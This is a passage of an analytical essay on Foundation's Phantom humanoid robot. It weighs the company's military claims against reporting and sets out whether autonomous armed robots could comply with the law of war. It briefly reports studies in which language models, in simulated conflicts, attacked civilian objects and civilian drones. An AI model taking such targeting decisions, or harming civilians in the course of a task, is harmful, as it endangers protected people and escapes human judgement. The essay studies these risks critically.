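Supporters of a ban on targeting people would oppose an autonomous Phantom even if it never made a mistake. Someone who objects only that the software is unreliable should accept the robot once the software is good enough. That position needs a test for what counts as good enough, and none of these companies appears to have published one. Amodei's statement gives no error rate or trial that would change his mind. Gariepy's email question only illustrates the problem, and OpenAI's "appropriate levels" can't be measured.

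Arkin came closer by proposing that robots should obey the law of war better than human soldiers do, but he didn't turn this into a number either. The Senate committee's bill describes what to test but doesn't set a pass mark. It would require weapons to work "as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries" and to be robust enough to "minimize failures", as the Arms Control Association quoted it.

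If the limit were one wrongful shooting in every 1,000 rooms, as in the earlier example, passing 100 test rooms would prove very little. A robot with exactly that error rate would have about a 90 per cent chance of getting through them without a mistake. Its chance of getting through *n* rooms is 0.999 to the power of *n*, which falls to 5 per cent at about 3,000 rooms. The Army would therefore need about that many rooms without a wrongful shooting to be reasonably confident that the robot met the limit. For a limit of one in 10,000, it would need about 30,000. It might have to start the tests again after a major software update.

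Even that would only show how Phantom behaves in rooms like the ones in the test. Gariepy worries about situations no tester thought of, such as a room with a mirror or a child in a Halloween costume. Testers can add these cases once somebody has imagined them, and they can make surprises rarer by trying the robot in many different places, but they can't show that none are left. People who say the technology isn't ready would have to decide how much of that uncertainty they could accept. If they would accept none, they are in practice asking for a permanent ban.

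Amodei also has a concern that better tests wouldn't resolve. As Duncan reported, he has warned that swarms of AI-powered drones could one day form an unbeatable army or follow every civilian around. Drones would be more useful for this if they didn't often crash or shoot at the wrong things. A government could also turn such an army on its own people without needing soldiers who were willing to obey. Engineers could therefore make this danger worse by satisfying Amodei's objection about reliability. His demand for oversight might address the danger, but he would have to explain who could stop a government from misusing weapons it controls.

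## What the Phantom robot has been shown to do

Outsiders have seen only one version of Phantom working, the MK-1. Foundation planned to release its successor, Phantom 2 or MK-2, in April 2026, but had not shown it publicly by mid-November, according to Focal News' *SoMa Robotics Startup Pivots from Factories to Battlefields* (2026). Almost all the evidence of what Phantom can do therefore comes from the MK-1, while most of Pathak's claims about combat concern later versions.

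### MK-1 and Phantom 2

The figures for Phantom 2 are the company's own, and nobody outside it seems to have checked them.

| | MK-1 | Phantom 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Height and weight | 5 ft 9 in, 175 lb (79 kg) | 6 ft, 200 lb (91 kg) |
| Payload | 20 to 36 kg, depending on the source | About 80 kg, or twice the MK-1's |
| Battery | None in the robot the BBC saw | 3 kilowatt-hours, for about six hours |
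| Water and dust | No protection | Protected against both |
| Falls | Withstands 12 to 15 G, can't get up | Withstands nearly 100 G, gets up by itself |

Sources disagree most about how much the robots can carry. For the MK-1, NewsNation and The Next Web gave 44 pounds (20 kg), Politis gave 25 to 30 kg, and Tangermann gave 80 pounds (36 kg). For Phantom 2, Politis gave about 80 kg, which matches the 175 pounds in the TIME story reprinted by The Independent (Uganda), but Pathak told CNBC only that the payload would double. A robot that can carry 80 kg might bring back a wounded soldier, while a 40 kg limit would restrict it to supplies such as ammunition and water.

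Reported prices vary even more. Jain reported for Reuters in July that Foundation sells robots to the government for $300,000 each. Politis put the military price at about $100,000, similar to a year's commercial lease. *Trump's son, the IDF and 1,000 robots for Hamas tunnels* (Even Chen, 2026) gives $150,000, citing The Telegraph. At the Reuters price, the 100,000 robots Pathak has talked about would cost $30 billion, twice the estimate given earlier.

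Fall forces are given in G, where one G is the ordinary pull of gravity. The average force on a falling robot, in G, is roughly the height of the fall divided by the stopping distance. If Phantom's chest drops one metre and stops within one centimetre, the average force is about 100 G. To stay below 15 G in the same fall, the MK-1 would need to stop over about seven centimetres. A mattress might give that much, but a concrete floor wouldn't. During TIME's visit in February, Phantoms crashed to the floor more than once. A tougher robot would survive more falls but could still kill someone it landed on. Prahlad Vadakkepat, a roboticist at the National University of Singapore, told TIME that a person who falls next to a baby knows how to land without hurting it, and asked whether a humanoid would.

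Phantom 2's claimed six hours on a three-kilowatt-hour battery allows an average draw of 500 watts. If the robot used 200 watts standing still and 1,000 watts carrying a load upstairs (both invented figures), it could last six hours by working for two and a quarter of them, but constant work would drain the battery in three. Six hours is therefore more believable for a robot that mostly keeps watch than for one that carries supplies all day. Robert Griffin, who works on humanoids at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), told the BBC, in the interview Hiru News republished, that six hours would be "very impressive".

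### Software and remote control

An operator can control Phantom with a virtual reality headset that tracks their hands, and the robot copies their movements. CNET's *Humanoid robots going to war?* describes how a reporter made the MK-1 punch, walk, fall and dance this way in October 2025.

When the robot works by itself, an AI system called Cortex controls it, using cameras in the helmet that cover every direction. Suppose someone tells Phantom to carry a crate to a basement. A "reasoning model", which Foundation has trained on examples of that kind of task, works out the steps. A "world model" then predicts the result of a particular movement, for instance that the crate would tip if Phantom lifted it by one corner. Foundation trains the world model on videos, simulations and the robot's own "free play". When the BBC visited in June, Phantom was playing with coloured children's blocks.

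World models help a robot move around and handle things. A good one might predict that a long object will fall if the person in the back room lets go of it. Recognising that the object is a broom, or that the person lives there, is a different task.

Cortex also needs training for each job. WIRED reported that humanoids often need special training for different kinds of ground and have trouble seeing and navigating in unfamiliar places. That is a serious weakness in a robot meant to enter strangers' houses. Foundation plans to use new AMD processors in Phantom 2. If Cortex can run entirely on the robot, jamming wouldn't stop the robot from moving.

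It is often unclear whether Cortex or a person with a headset is controlling the robot in a demonstration. The CNET reporter was plainly operating it. The BBC's account of the blocks and the walking doesn't make clear how much a person was helping, and neither do the reports of the mortar video and the visit to Gaza described below. WIRED noted that Foundation, like other humanoid makers, often portrays its robots as working autonomously. A video alone can't prove that they are, because an operator can stand out of view. There seems to be no public demonstration in which Phantom clearly carried out a military task by itself.

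### What happened in Ukraine

In February 2026 Foundation said it had sent two MK-1s to Ukraine. TIME reported that the robots would start with reconnaissance near the front. In May, The Next Web described completed tests focused on carrying supplies in hazardous areas. Foundation called this the first known deployment of humanoids in a combat theatre, and Pathak told CNBC that it had proved the robots could take over supply pickups that put soldiers in danger.

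Pathak gave conflicting accounts of whether the tests involved weapons. He told the BBC in June that weaponisation was part of the testing in Ukraine. In July he told Euronews that the robots had moved supplies and mapped building interiors there, and that weapons tests were still to come. Both statements can be true only if the weapons work was still being planned in June. The July account is more specific, so Phantom probably hadn't fired a weapon in Ukraine by July.

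The robots may not have done anything in Ukraine. According to Focal News, the journalist Craig Smith, who accompanied Foundation's team, said the robots never crossed the border. Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology organisation, confirmed that no demonstrations took place. LeBlanc later said by email that he hadn't meant to imply Foundation had given one.

Focal News is a small local outlet that seems to be retelling another publication's reporting, so these claims need some caution. But LeBlanc had no obvious reason to play down his own company's achievements, and his email is hard to reconcile with Pathak's claim of proof. Foundation may have held informal trials that didn't count as a demonstration, or trials later in the year, but the MK-1 would have been poorly equipped for them. It had no waterproofing, and the one the BBC saw had no battery and ran on a power cable,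 so it couldn't have carried ammunition across a field.

### Loading a mortar

In May 2026, Foundation released a video of Phantom "loading a mortar", as Duncan put it, and moving "gingerly". Most infantry mortars fire when a shell dropped into the tube hits a firing pin at the bottom, so loading a live shell also fires it, while a dummy shell just drops in. Neither Duncan nor Focal News reported that Phantom launched anything, and Pathak told the BBC that the work with the US military covered handling weapons and not firing them. A trained soldier loads a mortar in seconds, but Focal News reported that Phantom failed to finish the task in 15 minutes during a visit in July. The evidence therefore only partly supports the claim that Phantom loaded a mortar.

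Scott Patterson, a Marine veteran who runs a robotics laundry company in San Francisco, watched the video and thought the humanoid was unnecessary. "You just make an auto turret," he told the reporter. Foundation argues that one robot could replace many specialized machines. That would be a good answer to Patterson if Phantom could use several weapons reasonably well, but so far it has struggled with one of the simpler jobs in a mortar crew.

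TIME's reporter also saw Phantom hold a revolver, a pistol, a shotgun and a replica rifle. But its hands are weak and it has no proper wrists. Pathak said the next hands would have wrists to help it fire weapons, which suggests that the current ones aren't good enough for that.

### The American contracts

Foundation's $24 million in research contracts covers feasibility tests with the Army, Navy and Air Force in inspection, logistics and weapons handling, according to The Next Web. TIME reported that one of the contracts is a late-stage award under a federal small-business program, which effectively makes Foundation an approved military supplier.

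Focal News found no $24 million contract with Foundation in federal spending records, but it did find four contracts worth $3.22 million in total with Foundation's subsidiary Boardwalk Robotics. This broadly fits WIRED's finding that the contracts came through Boardwalk and IHMC. If the $24 million total is right, about $21 million of it would have to come through IHMC, whose military humanoid projects focus on uses other than combat. In November LeBlanc said that Foundation and a company it had acquired had received more than $70 million in contracts and funding from the US military, but nobody has independently confirmed that figure.

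These contracts show that the Pentagon is interested in humanoids, but a research contract pays a company to find out whether something works. The Army is also looking beyond Foundation through a program called xTechHumanoids, which funds technology for "militarized humanoid capabilities". Terrill (2026), in *US Army competition explores military uses for humanoid robots*, described the effort as "still a long way off from mass-producing Terminators".

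### The target of 10,000 robots

In 2025 Foundation aimed to build 40 robots that year, 10,000 in 2026 and 50,000 by the end of 2027, according to The Next Web. The company had raised roughly $21 million, or about $2,100 for each of the 10,000 robots planned for 2026, so it would have needed much more investment or customers who paid in advance.

By May 2026 Pathak was talking about thousands of robots that year. In July he told Reuters that a factory able to build 5,000 a year would open in October, followed by another able to build 50,000 a year. Even if the first factory had opened at full capacity on 1 October, it would have built only about 1,250 robots by the end of December. So by the summer, the company could no longer have reached 10,000 under its own plans.

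Tangermann reported in September that Foundation had rolled out around ten robots by Pathak's count, though Pathak may have given that figure some time earlier. No exact total for 2026 is public, but Foundation almost certainly missed the target by thousands.

Foundation told Reuters that its MK-1 robots contributed to building more than 24,000 cars in 2025. Even a small fleet could reach that number, because a single robot that moves one part for each passing car could "contribute" to thousands of them. Factory robots also repeat the same task in the same place, so this work is a poor guide to what the robot would do in a house it has never seen.

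### Talks with the Israeli military

In November several outlets reported that Israel might buy up to 1,000 Phantoms, based on a Financial Times interview with LeBlanc published on 11 November. In *Eric Trump's Humanoid Robots To Be Used In Gaza Genocide*, the blogger Johnstone (2026) quotes the article's opening, which describes talks about robots that would patrol Hamas tunnels "and potentially engage in combat".

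LeBlanc said he had met senior Israeli officers in September for preliminary talks and toured tunnels in Gaza with an MK-1. He described robots that would scan tunnels, find tripwires and disarm booby traps so that soldiers didn't have to go first. Combat was a possibility for later. The Telegraph reported that Israel was expected to buy the robots, but Even Chen pointed out that there is no public contract, order or delivery date. The Israeli military referred the Financial Times to the defence ministry, which declined to comment.

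A robot could be useful in a tunnel, but Phantom would have difficulty operating there. The tunnel may be wet and dusty, radio signals fade quickly underground, and a Phantom that fell over a tripwire would still be on the ground when the soldiers arrived. Taking an MK-1 on a tour doesn't show that it can find or disarm a trap. At the prices reported for Phantom, 1,000 robots would cost between $100 million and $300 million, so Foundation had a strong reason to publicise even early talks. LeBlanc, whom Even Chen described as the company's president, is the only named source for the talks.

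### Ukraine's wheeled and tracked robots

Ukraine already uses other ground robots on a large scale. Brave1 counted more than 7,000 operations in January 2026, mostly to carry supplies, according to eWeek's *Humanoid Military Robots Deployed to Ukraine for Battlefield Testing*. If Foundation had ten working Phantoms and each completed one mission a day, they would complete 310 in a 31-day month, less than 5 per cent as many.

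These machines have also had some success in combat. TIME reported that in late January three Russian soldiers came out of a building and surrendered to an armed Ukrainian ground robot, which it described as a small unmanned tank. The robot didn't need legs or hands to do this. (It also doesn't follow that the robot recognised the surrender by itself, since an operator may have been watching.)

Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told CNBC that making a robot look human is complex and expensive, whereas the war in Ukraine has shown the value of adapting quickly and building cheaply. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, expects tracked, flying and underwater robots to replace human forces before humanoids do.

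Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, was more favourable. She pointed out that stairwells, ladders, basements and narrow corridors are built for people, so humanoids could have an advantage there over tracked and four-legged robots. Pathak makes the same argument, and it is plausible. But for its first tests Foundation chose carrying supplies to the front, a job mostly done outdoors, where wheels and tracks already work. A more useful trial would send Phantom and a tracked robot into the same unfamiliar building and compare how many rooms each reached and how often each got stuck. Foundation doesn't appear to have published such a trial.

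### How far away a combat humanoid is

Foundation told CNBC in May 2026 that it wanted Phantoms on the front line with the US military within 12 to 18 months. Most independent experts think that is far too soon. Giuseppe Loianno, who runs a robotics laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, said the technology is "a decade or even more" behind what the market expects. Rodney Brooks, a robotics pioneer at MIT, also expects it to take more than ten years for humanoids to work reliably in complex, unfamiliar places. In his experience, going from a solid laboratory demonstration to a first deployment alone takes at least ten years.

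Fankhauser, the adviser at Robozaps, told the BBC that today's commercial humanoids can barely pack boxes in a warehouse, "let alone open a door". Pathak wants robots that can enter buildings, and if Fankhauser is right, current humanoids can't yet do the first thing that requires. Griffin gave a harder example, in which a robot has to jump through a window of unknown height, land on uneven ground and immediately find its way around the room. He sees value in humanoids that reduce the danger to soldiers, but said that such systems "don't know how to handle open-ended uncertainty yet". His assessment is especially useful because he advised Boardwalk and knows some of the technology that Foundation bought.

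Other people in the industry are more optimistic. The anonymous roboticist who spoke to WIRED thought combat humanoids were "so close to feasible" that it was surprising armies weren't already using them. Adcock of Scout AI told TIME they were "probably a couple years" from combat, though he sits on the board of a humanoid company and so has an interest in a short forecast. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as deployment. A few remotely controlled robots could inspect a tunnel long before thousands of autonomous ones could search a city. Brooks's ten-year estimate is a rule of thumb from earlier robots. Fast progress in AI might shorten it, but better software alone won't give Phantom stronger hands or a bigger battery.

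Foundation doesn't deny that the MK-1 is limited. LeBlanc called the current robots "the first flatfooted and clumsy attempt" at machines that will fight wars. Pathak said drones and machine guns also had to reach customers before they became good. The company says its military trials led it to redesign Phantom 2 for rough outdoor use. The MK-1's falls don't support a 2027 deadline, though they don't prove that Phantom 2 will fail, since early versions of new machines are often bad.

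### Choosing targets

Foundation has not publicly shown Phantom choosing a target, and no public test has shown it telling a fighter from a civilian, recognising a surrender, or aiming and firing at anything on its own. Holding a shotgun doesn't require any of these judgements, and neither does loading a mortar, because soldiers decide where the shell will land when they aim the tube.

Evidence from other systems gives some reason for doubt. Griffin told the BBC that soldiers have easily fooled AI by doing something unusual, such as somersaulting or putting cardboard boxes over their heads. Those systems weren't Phantom, and engineers can train software to recognise a trick once they know about it, but an enemy would then try another.

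Foundation could also buy targeting software from another company instead of writing its own, so Phantom's slow progress with hands and balance isn't a reliable guide to when it might be able to choose targets. But if Phantom 2's new wrists are good enough, Foundation might have a robot that can fire a rifle in 2027, before anyone has shown that its software can identify the right targets.

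## Could an armed robot obey the law of war?

The law of war doesn't forbid a weapon just because it chooses its own targets. Schmitt and Thurnher defended this view in *Out of the Loop* (2013), when they were law professors at the US Naval War College. They distinguished between having a weapon and using it in a particular place. A rifle is legal, although a soldier can commit a crime with it. Likewise, a machine that can't tell soldiers from civilians could legally attack tanks in a remote desert, because there would be no civilians there to hit by mistake.

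But Schmitt and Thurnher also wrote that an autonomous weapon meant to attack people in cities must be able to tell civilians from fighters. If it can't, it is illegal in itself, however carefully a commander uses it. Pathak wants robots that enter buildings, where fighters and residents often mix, so even the lawyers who defend autonomous weapons would want proof that Phantom can tell them apart.

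The International Committee of the Red Cross takes a stricter view in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). It holds that the law's duties bind people, who cannot pass them to a machine. A soldier who enters the back room can see who is there before judging whether to shoot, but an officer who sends in an autonomous Phantom has to judge beforehand that every shot it might fire while switched on would be lawful, whoever sets it off.

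### Telling a fighter from a civilian

Recognising a uniform or a rifle is a matter of perception, but many fighters don't wear uniforms, and civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Judging whether they are doing so can require a guess about their intentions. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. If he means to sell them, he is still protected, but if he is taking them to the enemy, soldiers may lawfully attack him. A camera would record the same theft in both cases. In the back room, a resident might hold a real rifle because he thinks burglars have broken in, and a robot that correctly identified the rifle could still mistake him for a fighter.

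When in doubt, an attacker must treat a person as a civilian. Schmitt and Thurnher interpreted "doubt" as enough doubt to make a reasonable attacker hesitate, and suggested engineers could turn it into a threshold. The software would lower its estimate that someone is a fighter if the person is the size of a child, raise it if the person fires a weapon, and hold fire unless the estimate was high enough. Schmitt and Thurnher admitted that measuring doubt this way would be very difficult. They also thought a person would have to set the threshold, and that it could be lower in the middle of a battle than in a quiet district.

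A robot could avoid some of this difficulty by shooting only at people who have shot at it. Gunfire is easier to detect than intention, and the robot can wait for it because an army can accept losing a robot. This would be one of the safest ways to use an armed Phantom, although the robot could return fire only if it survived the first shot.

Tests of military recognition software have mostly involved easier problems than this one. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of widely available detection models on 3,316 video frames from military sites in France and Norway. The models only had to find people and vehicles. The best one had an average precision of almost 30 per cent. This score falls when a detector misses things, reports things that aren't there or marks their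 position badly, so it doesn't mean the model missed 70 per cent of the people. Many of the objects were small or partly hidden by trees, and the models had learned from civilian pictures. A person across a room would be easier to find. But the test put soldiers and civilians in the same category, "person", so it didn't measure whether the models could tell them apart.

In another test, reported in *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) asked a model to name the types of military vehicle in images from three videos of the war in Ukraine. It was right 81 per cent of the time in one video, 88 per cent in another and only 45 per cent in the third, depending on the video's quality. The model had no special training for the task, so a purpose-built system would probably do better. But a commander who knew only the model's average accuracy would have had no warning that it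 would do so much worse on the third video. Dust, smoke and darkness could make a robot's accuracy vary in a similar way from one house to the next.

Software has the most trouble when a harmless thing looks much like a target. *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (2026) tested three AI models in a simulated drone defence, where they had to attack hostile drones and spare birds and civilian drones. They attacked a bird at most once in 240 games, but each attacked civilian drones dozens of times or more. Birds have a distinctive outline, but a civilian drone can look much like a hostile one. Fighters without uniforms and the residents of a house look even more alike.

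The war in Ukraine hasn't yet supplied the missing evidence. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from CSIS, the think tank where Bondar works, reports that automatic target recognition is already routine in the war, but that nobody has fielded a drone that can do everything from planning its route to choosing its target without a link to an operator, though Russia's V2U comes closest. The paper gives no figures for how often the software picks the wrong target. Swissinfo reported that in 2026 the UN and the Red Cross couldn't confirm that anyone had ever used a fully autonomous weapon. Nobody seems to have published measurements of how well the AI models that control humanoids perform in an unfamiliar house under combat conditions.

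### Why accuracy depends on who is in the building

Even a high accuracy figure can mislead. Suppose a robot meets 100 people in an apartment block, 10 of them fighters, and its software classifies both fighters and civilians correctly 95 per cent of the time. On average, it flags 9.5 of the fighters and 4.5 of the 90 civilians as fighters, so about a third of the people it flags are civilians.

| Fighters among 100 people | Accuracy | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Civilians as a share of those flagged |
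| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 95% | 9.5 | 4.5 | 32% |
| 10 | 99% | 9.9 | 0.9 | 8% |
| 50 | 95% | 47.5 | 2.5 | 5% |
| 1 | 99% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 50% |

The reason is that a small error rate produces many mistakes when it applies to a large group. If *p* is the proportion of fighters and *a* is the accuracy, the share of flagged people who are civilians is (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*) / [(1 − *p*)(1 − *a*) + *pa*]. That share is lower for software that is 95 per cent accurate when the building holds 50 fighters than for software that is 99 per cent accurate when it holds 10. An accuracy figure is therefore of little use to a commander who doesn't have a good idea of how many of the people inside are fighters.

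This is also one way the software in the earlier example could become overconfident. Suppose engineers test the robot on equal numbers of actors playing fighters and residents. Its flags are right 95 per cent of the time, and the engineers report that figure to the Army. In the apartment block, with the same software and settings, its flags would be right only 68 per cent of the time.

Engineers could make the robot more cautious. If it wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of civilians but found only 80 per cent of the fighters, it would flag eight fighters and 0.9 civilians, so about a tenth of those flagged would be civilians. But it would miss two fighters on average instead of half a fighter. Missed fighters matter more if soldiers are following the robot through the door than if it is alone.

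### Recognising surrender and wounds

A fighter who surrenders, or whose wounds leave him defenceless, is no longer a lawful target. The robot has to see what he is doing and work out what he means by it. The ICRC points out that there is no single agreed way to surrender. Even a white flag is ambiguous, because France regards it as a surrender while the United States regards it as a request to negotiate. A man putting his rifle on the floor may move much like one about to raise it to his shoulder. Wounded people may lie still, wave their arms in pain or crawl towards the enemy to get help.

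Phantom could make some of these cases easier by telling everyone in the room to drop what they are holding and lie down. That wouldn't help with people who can't hear or understand the order, such as a deaf resident or an unconscious fighter, or with someone too frightened to move. The robot would have to avoid treating their failure to obey as a threat.

Schmitt and Thurnher acknowledged in 2013 that software for recognising gestures and intentions was at an early stage, although a US Navy laboratory had some initial success with simple gestures. They argued that humans also fire weapons at people whose intentions they cannot see. A pilot may fire a missile at an aircraft from beyond visual range, for example, and nobody considers the missile illegal for that reason.

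Long-range attacks show that the law doesn't always require an attacker to read a person's face. But a man three metres from Phantom can raise his hands to surrender, while an enemy pilot can't easily surrender to a missile fired from a hundred kilometres away. A human soldier in the doorway would have to notice the raised hands, and a robot that ignored them would give the man less protection than the law calls for at that distance.

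AI has improved a lot since 2013, and a modern vision model can often describe a person with raised hands. But there doesn't seem to be any public test of how reliably these models recognise surrender in smoke or bad light, or when an enemy is faking it. The law also forbids an army to fight on the basis that there will be no survivors, and the ICRC argues that an army could break this rule by sending in large numbers of machines that can't recognise surrender. A force of 100,000 Phantoms would make this a practical concern.

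### Judging whether civilian harm is excessive

Judging proportionality requires predicting how many civilians an attack will harm, then making a value judgement about whether that is too many for the expected military gain.

Machines can help predict civilian casualties. The US military already estimates them from a weapon's precision and blast, the structure of nearby buildings and the likelihood that people are inside. Schmitt and Thurnher thought an autonomous weapon could do similar calculations. In the American system, however, the estimate only determines how senior the approving officer must be. That officer then has to decide whether the military gain is worth the harm, which depends on the state of the war. Destroying a command post matters less once the enemy is close to defeat.

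They doubted that machines would soon be able to make this judgement well, so they proposed that people make it in advance. A commander might allow a weapon to destroy a tank if it estimated that the attack would kill no more than one civilian. The commander would either keep such limits very low or adjust them as the battle changed. The weapon would apply the limit without having to decide what a life is worth.

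For a Phantom with a rifle, a commander could set the limit at zero, so that the robot never fires if its software predicts it will hit a bystander. This would be stricter than the law and would take most of the value judgement away from the machine. But the robot would still have to detect anyone behind the target, and bullets can go through a thin wall into a room it hasn't scanned. The limit also wouldn't protect a resident the robot had misidentified as a fighter, because the software would count him as the target, not a bystander.

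An alternative is to let an AI model weigh each case. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on 136 written scenarios based on wars since 1945, with complications such as human shields and protected buildings. The most advanced commercial models generally stayed within the law. Small models of the kind that could run on a weapon's own computer did much worse, with violation rates approaching 70 per cent. Models also did worse when compressed to save computing power or given incomplete information, and better when made to reason step by step. A robot that must keep working when its link fails would need a model small enough to run on board, and step-by-step reasoning takes time that Pathak's emergencies may not allow.

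*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes an earlier test in which every language model attacked some civilian objects in simulated conflicts, with violation rates ranging from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. The average number of expected civilian casualties the models accepted rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the later ones. Newer models may well do better. In both tests, though, the models received a description of the situation in words. Phantom would have to work out for itself what was happening, and even a perfectly reasoned decision could be wrong if the robot had mistakenly concluded that a man had a rifle.

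### Calling off an attack

Suppose a commander watches a house for an hour, sees only armed men, and sends Phantom in. Five minutes later, a family enters through the back door. The law requires an attacker to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes clear that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive. According to the ICRC, neither good instructions beforehand nor an automatic shutdown in the robot satisfies this duty.

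Engineers could easily make Phantom stop when an operator presses a button, a timer runs out or it reaches the garden wall. Making the robot detect by itself that the facts behind its orders have changed would be much harder. It would have to see the family, identify them as residents and predict that continuing would endanger them. If it fails at any of these steps and nobody is watching, the attack will continue.

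The duty to take precautions also covers the choice of weapon, and the two sides largely agree on this point. Schmitt and Thurnher wrote that an army may not use an autonomous weapon if it expects a human-controlled one to cause less civilian harm, unless that weapon is less likely to succeed or puts its operator in significant danger. The ICRC argues that the rules may require an army to use a slower weapon if that lets a person step in.

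This is a serious problem for an autonomous Phantom, because the obvious alternative is the same Phantom under remote control. If the link works and the operator is better at recognising civilians, the law would generally require the Army to use the operator. Pathak would need to show that the software makes fewer mistakes, or that jamming or lack of time would prevent the operator from doing the job. Even then, the Army would have to consider whether it could wait or find another way in.

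If the software became better than the operator, the same rule would give a commander with both options a legal reason to let the robot decide. Schmitt and Thurnher warned that a ban would take this choice away and could lead to more civilian deaths.

### The comparison with human soldiers

Defenders of autonomous weapons object that critics compare machines with an ideal soldier who doesn't exist. The law requires an attacker to act reasonably, not perfectly, and Schmitt and Thurnher argued that it can't require more of a machine than of a person. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner because they believed it was diving to attack them, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. In 1994 American fighter pilots flew close to two US Army helicopters over Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi ones and shot them down.

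Trabucco and Heller, in *Beyond the Ban*, collected more evidence of this kind. Friendly fire caused 24 per cent of American casualties in the 1991 Gulf War and destroyed 27 of the 35 armoured vehicles the US lost. Noise, heat, lack of sleep and fear make people worse at identifying what they see. In one set of experiments, people holding a gun were more likely to think that others were holding guns too, so an armed soldier may be more likely to mistake a broom for a gun.

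They also wrote that human misidentification caused nearly half of all civilian casualties in the war in Afghanistan. The figure probably refers to attacks by the US-led coalition, since it can hardly include the many people killed by Taliban bombs. Even so, it is a strong argument against assuming that soldiers reliably identify targets correctly.

A robot could also make violations harder to hide. *Warfare* (2026) cites research suggesting that up to 45 per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of Marines would not report a comrade who injured or killed an innocent person. Phantom could keep a recording, but the recording would help only if the Army preserved it and let investigators see it.

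This evidence makes the case for machines plausible, but it doesn't establish that any existing machine is better than a soldier. Trabucco and Heller themselves say that nobody has systematically compared soldiers and autonomous weapons. They propose breaking each legal duty into small tasks and testing both soldiers and machines on each one. In one of their examples, women are cutting grass with metal sickles near the site of an earlier attack. A soldier or a robot would have to recognise that their clothes aren't uniforms, that they are cutting grass and not digging a defensive position, and that the sickles aren't rifles. Researchers could measure the error rate on each task.

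Such a comparison should include remote operators, who aren't in danger themselves, as well as soldiers at the scene. The *Vincennes* case doesn't clearly favour autonomy. The ship's computers measured the aircraft's movement correctly, but they might still not have recognised it as an airliner. A clearer display might have saved the passengers while leaving the decision to fire with the crew.

Like the software, a soldier who was 95 per cent accurate in the apartment block would find that a third of the people he identified as fighters were civilians. But he can use what he knows about the place, ask a neighbour or change his mind when several supposed fighters turn out to be harmless. Software could learn to do some of this, and the useful test is whether it does so in buildings it has never seen.

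### Limiting the place, time and targets

The defenders also reply that commanders would limit a robot's mission. Schmitt and Thurnher expected people to restrict where an autonomous weapon operates, how long it operates and what it may attack. For example, an army might watch a tunnel for two days, then send in Phantom with orders to attack only people who fire at the robot and to leave after 20 minutes.

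Such limits can make mediocre software much safer. In the illustration, raising the number of fighters from 10 to 50 in every 100 people cut the civilian share of those flagged from 32 to 5 per cent without improving the robot. If the tunnel contained no civilians, the robot couldn't mistake one for a fighter, but it could still shoot someone who was surrendering. An army that thinks a tunnel is empty of civilians may also be wrong, because hostages and families sheltering from bombs are sometimes in such places.

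The Red Cross also wants limits on where and when autonomous weapons are used, but doesn't think such limits are enough when the targets are people. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) says the organization can hardly imagine a realistic combat situation in which using autonomous weapons against people wouldn't create a significant risk of breaking the law. It mentions wounded, sick and surrendering fighters as well as civilians. This is why the ICRC's proposed treaty would ban autonomous weapons that target people.

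This disagreement is partly about technology. The ICRC claims that only humans can reliably judge the context of a gesture, but better AI might prove that wrong. The two sides also disagree about what it means for a person to judge an attack. Schmitt and Thurnher think a human has made the necessary judgement by setting the thresholds and choosing the house. The ICRC replies that such a person doesn't know who will be shot, or when, and so can't properly assess whether the target is protected. More accurate software would make this arrangement less dangerous, but the commander still wouldn't know who was in the house.

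### Weapons reviews under Article 36

A government is supposed to deal with these problems before it gives a weapon to its troops. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires member states to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States hasn't joined the protocol, but it reviews its new weapons anyway.

Reviewers can assess a conventional rifle by looking at the bullet, the range and the injuries it causes, but for an autonomous Phantom they would also have to predict whom it will shoot. The ICRC says they need to be able to understand, predict and explain how the weapon behaves in its normal conditions of use. If they can't, the ICRC considers using the weapon equivalent to firing blindly.

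AI makes this difficult even before it starts learning in the field. With traditional software, engineers can check how each written rule might fail. Alblas and colleagues explain that a vision model has no such list of rules, and that nobody can test it on every possible image. Reviewers have to judge it by its behaviour on a limited set of examples. If another company made the model, reviewers may not even know what images it was trained on. This would apply to Phantom if Foundation bought the robot's targeting software.

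The researchers tried using other AI models to find patterns in a model's mistakes, such as a tendency to fail in snow. Their method picked out the artificial snow, rain and blur they had added to pictures of dogs. With pictures of military vehicles, it grouped the images by their surroundings, but its descriptions of the groups overlapped. The researchers concluded that such tools might speed up testing in future but couldn't yet replace human inspection.

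A robot that learns may also stop behaving as it did in its tests. The ICRC says a government must review a weapon again whenever learning changes how it selects or attacks targets. The ICRC also thinks a weapon is probably illegal in itself if its software can change during an attack in ways the user can't foresee.

An army can avoid the worst of this by freezing the software before each mission and installing only updates that reviewers have approved. But Foundation improves its AI by training it on new data, and an enemy's tricks will create pressure to update it often. If the Army updated Phantom every month and repeated the 3,000-room test described earlier after each update, it would have to test about 100 rooms a day. The Army could run some of those tests in simulation if the simulated residents behaved enough like real ones.

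## Does speed require taking the human out of the decision?

Pathak wants to reduce human involvement when a robot has under a minute to act. Defenders of this idea often point out that warships already fire at missiles without waiting for approval. Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, told Duncan that many objections to autonomous weapons overlook what modern militaries already use. The warship example applies to Phantom only if the robot would have as little time to act as a ship's gun does.

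### Seconds at sea

The Close-In Weapon System is a ship's last defence against missiles. The most widely used version, Phalanx, is a radar-guided gun that fires 20-millimetre rounds. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15*, it automatically detects, evaluates, tracks and shoots at missiles and aircraft, then checks whether it has destroyed them. Kunstmann (2025), in *Close-in Weapons Systems*, described it as built for responses "that exceed human reaction times".

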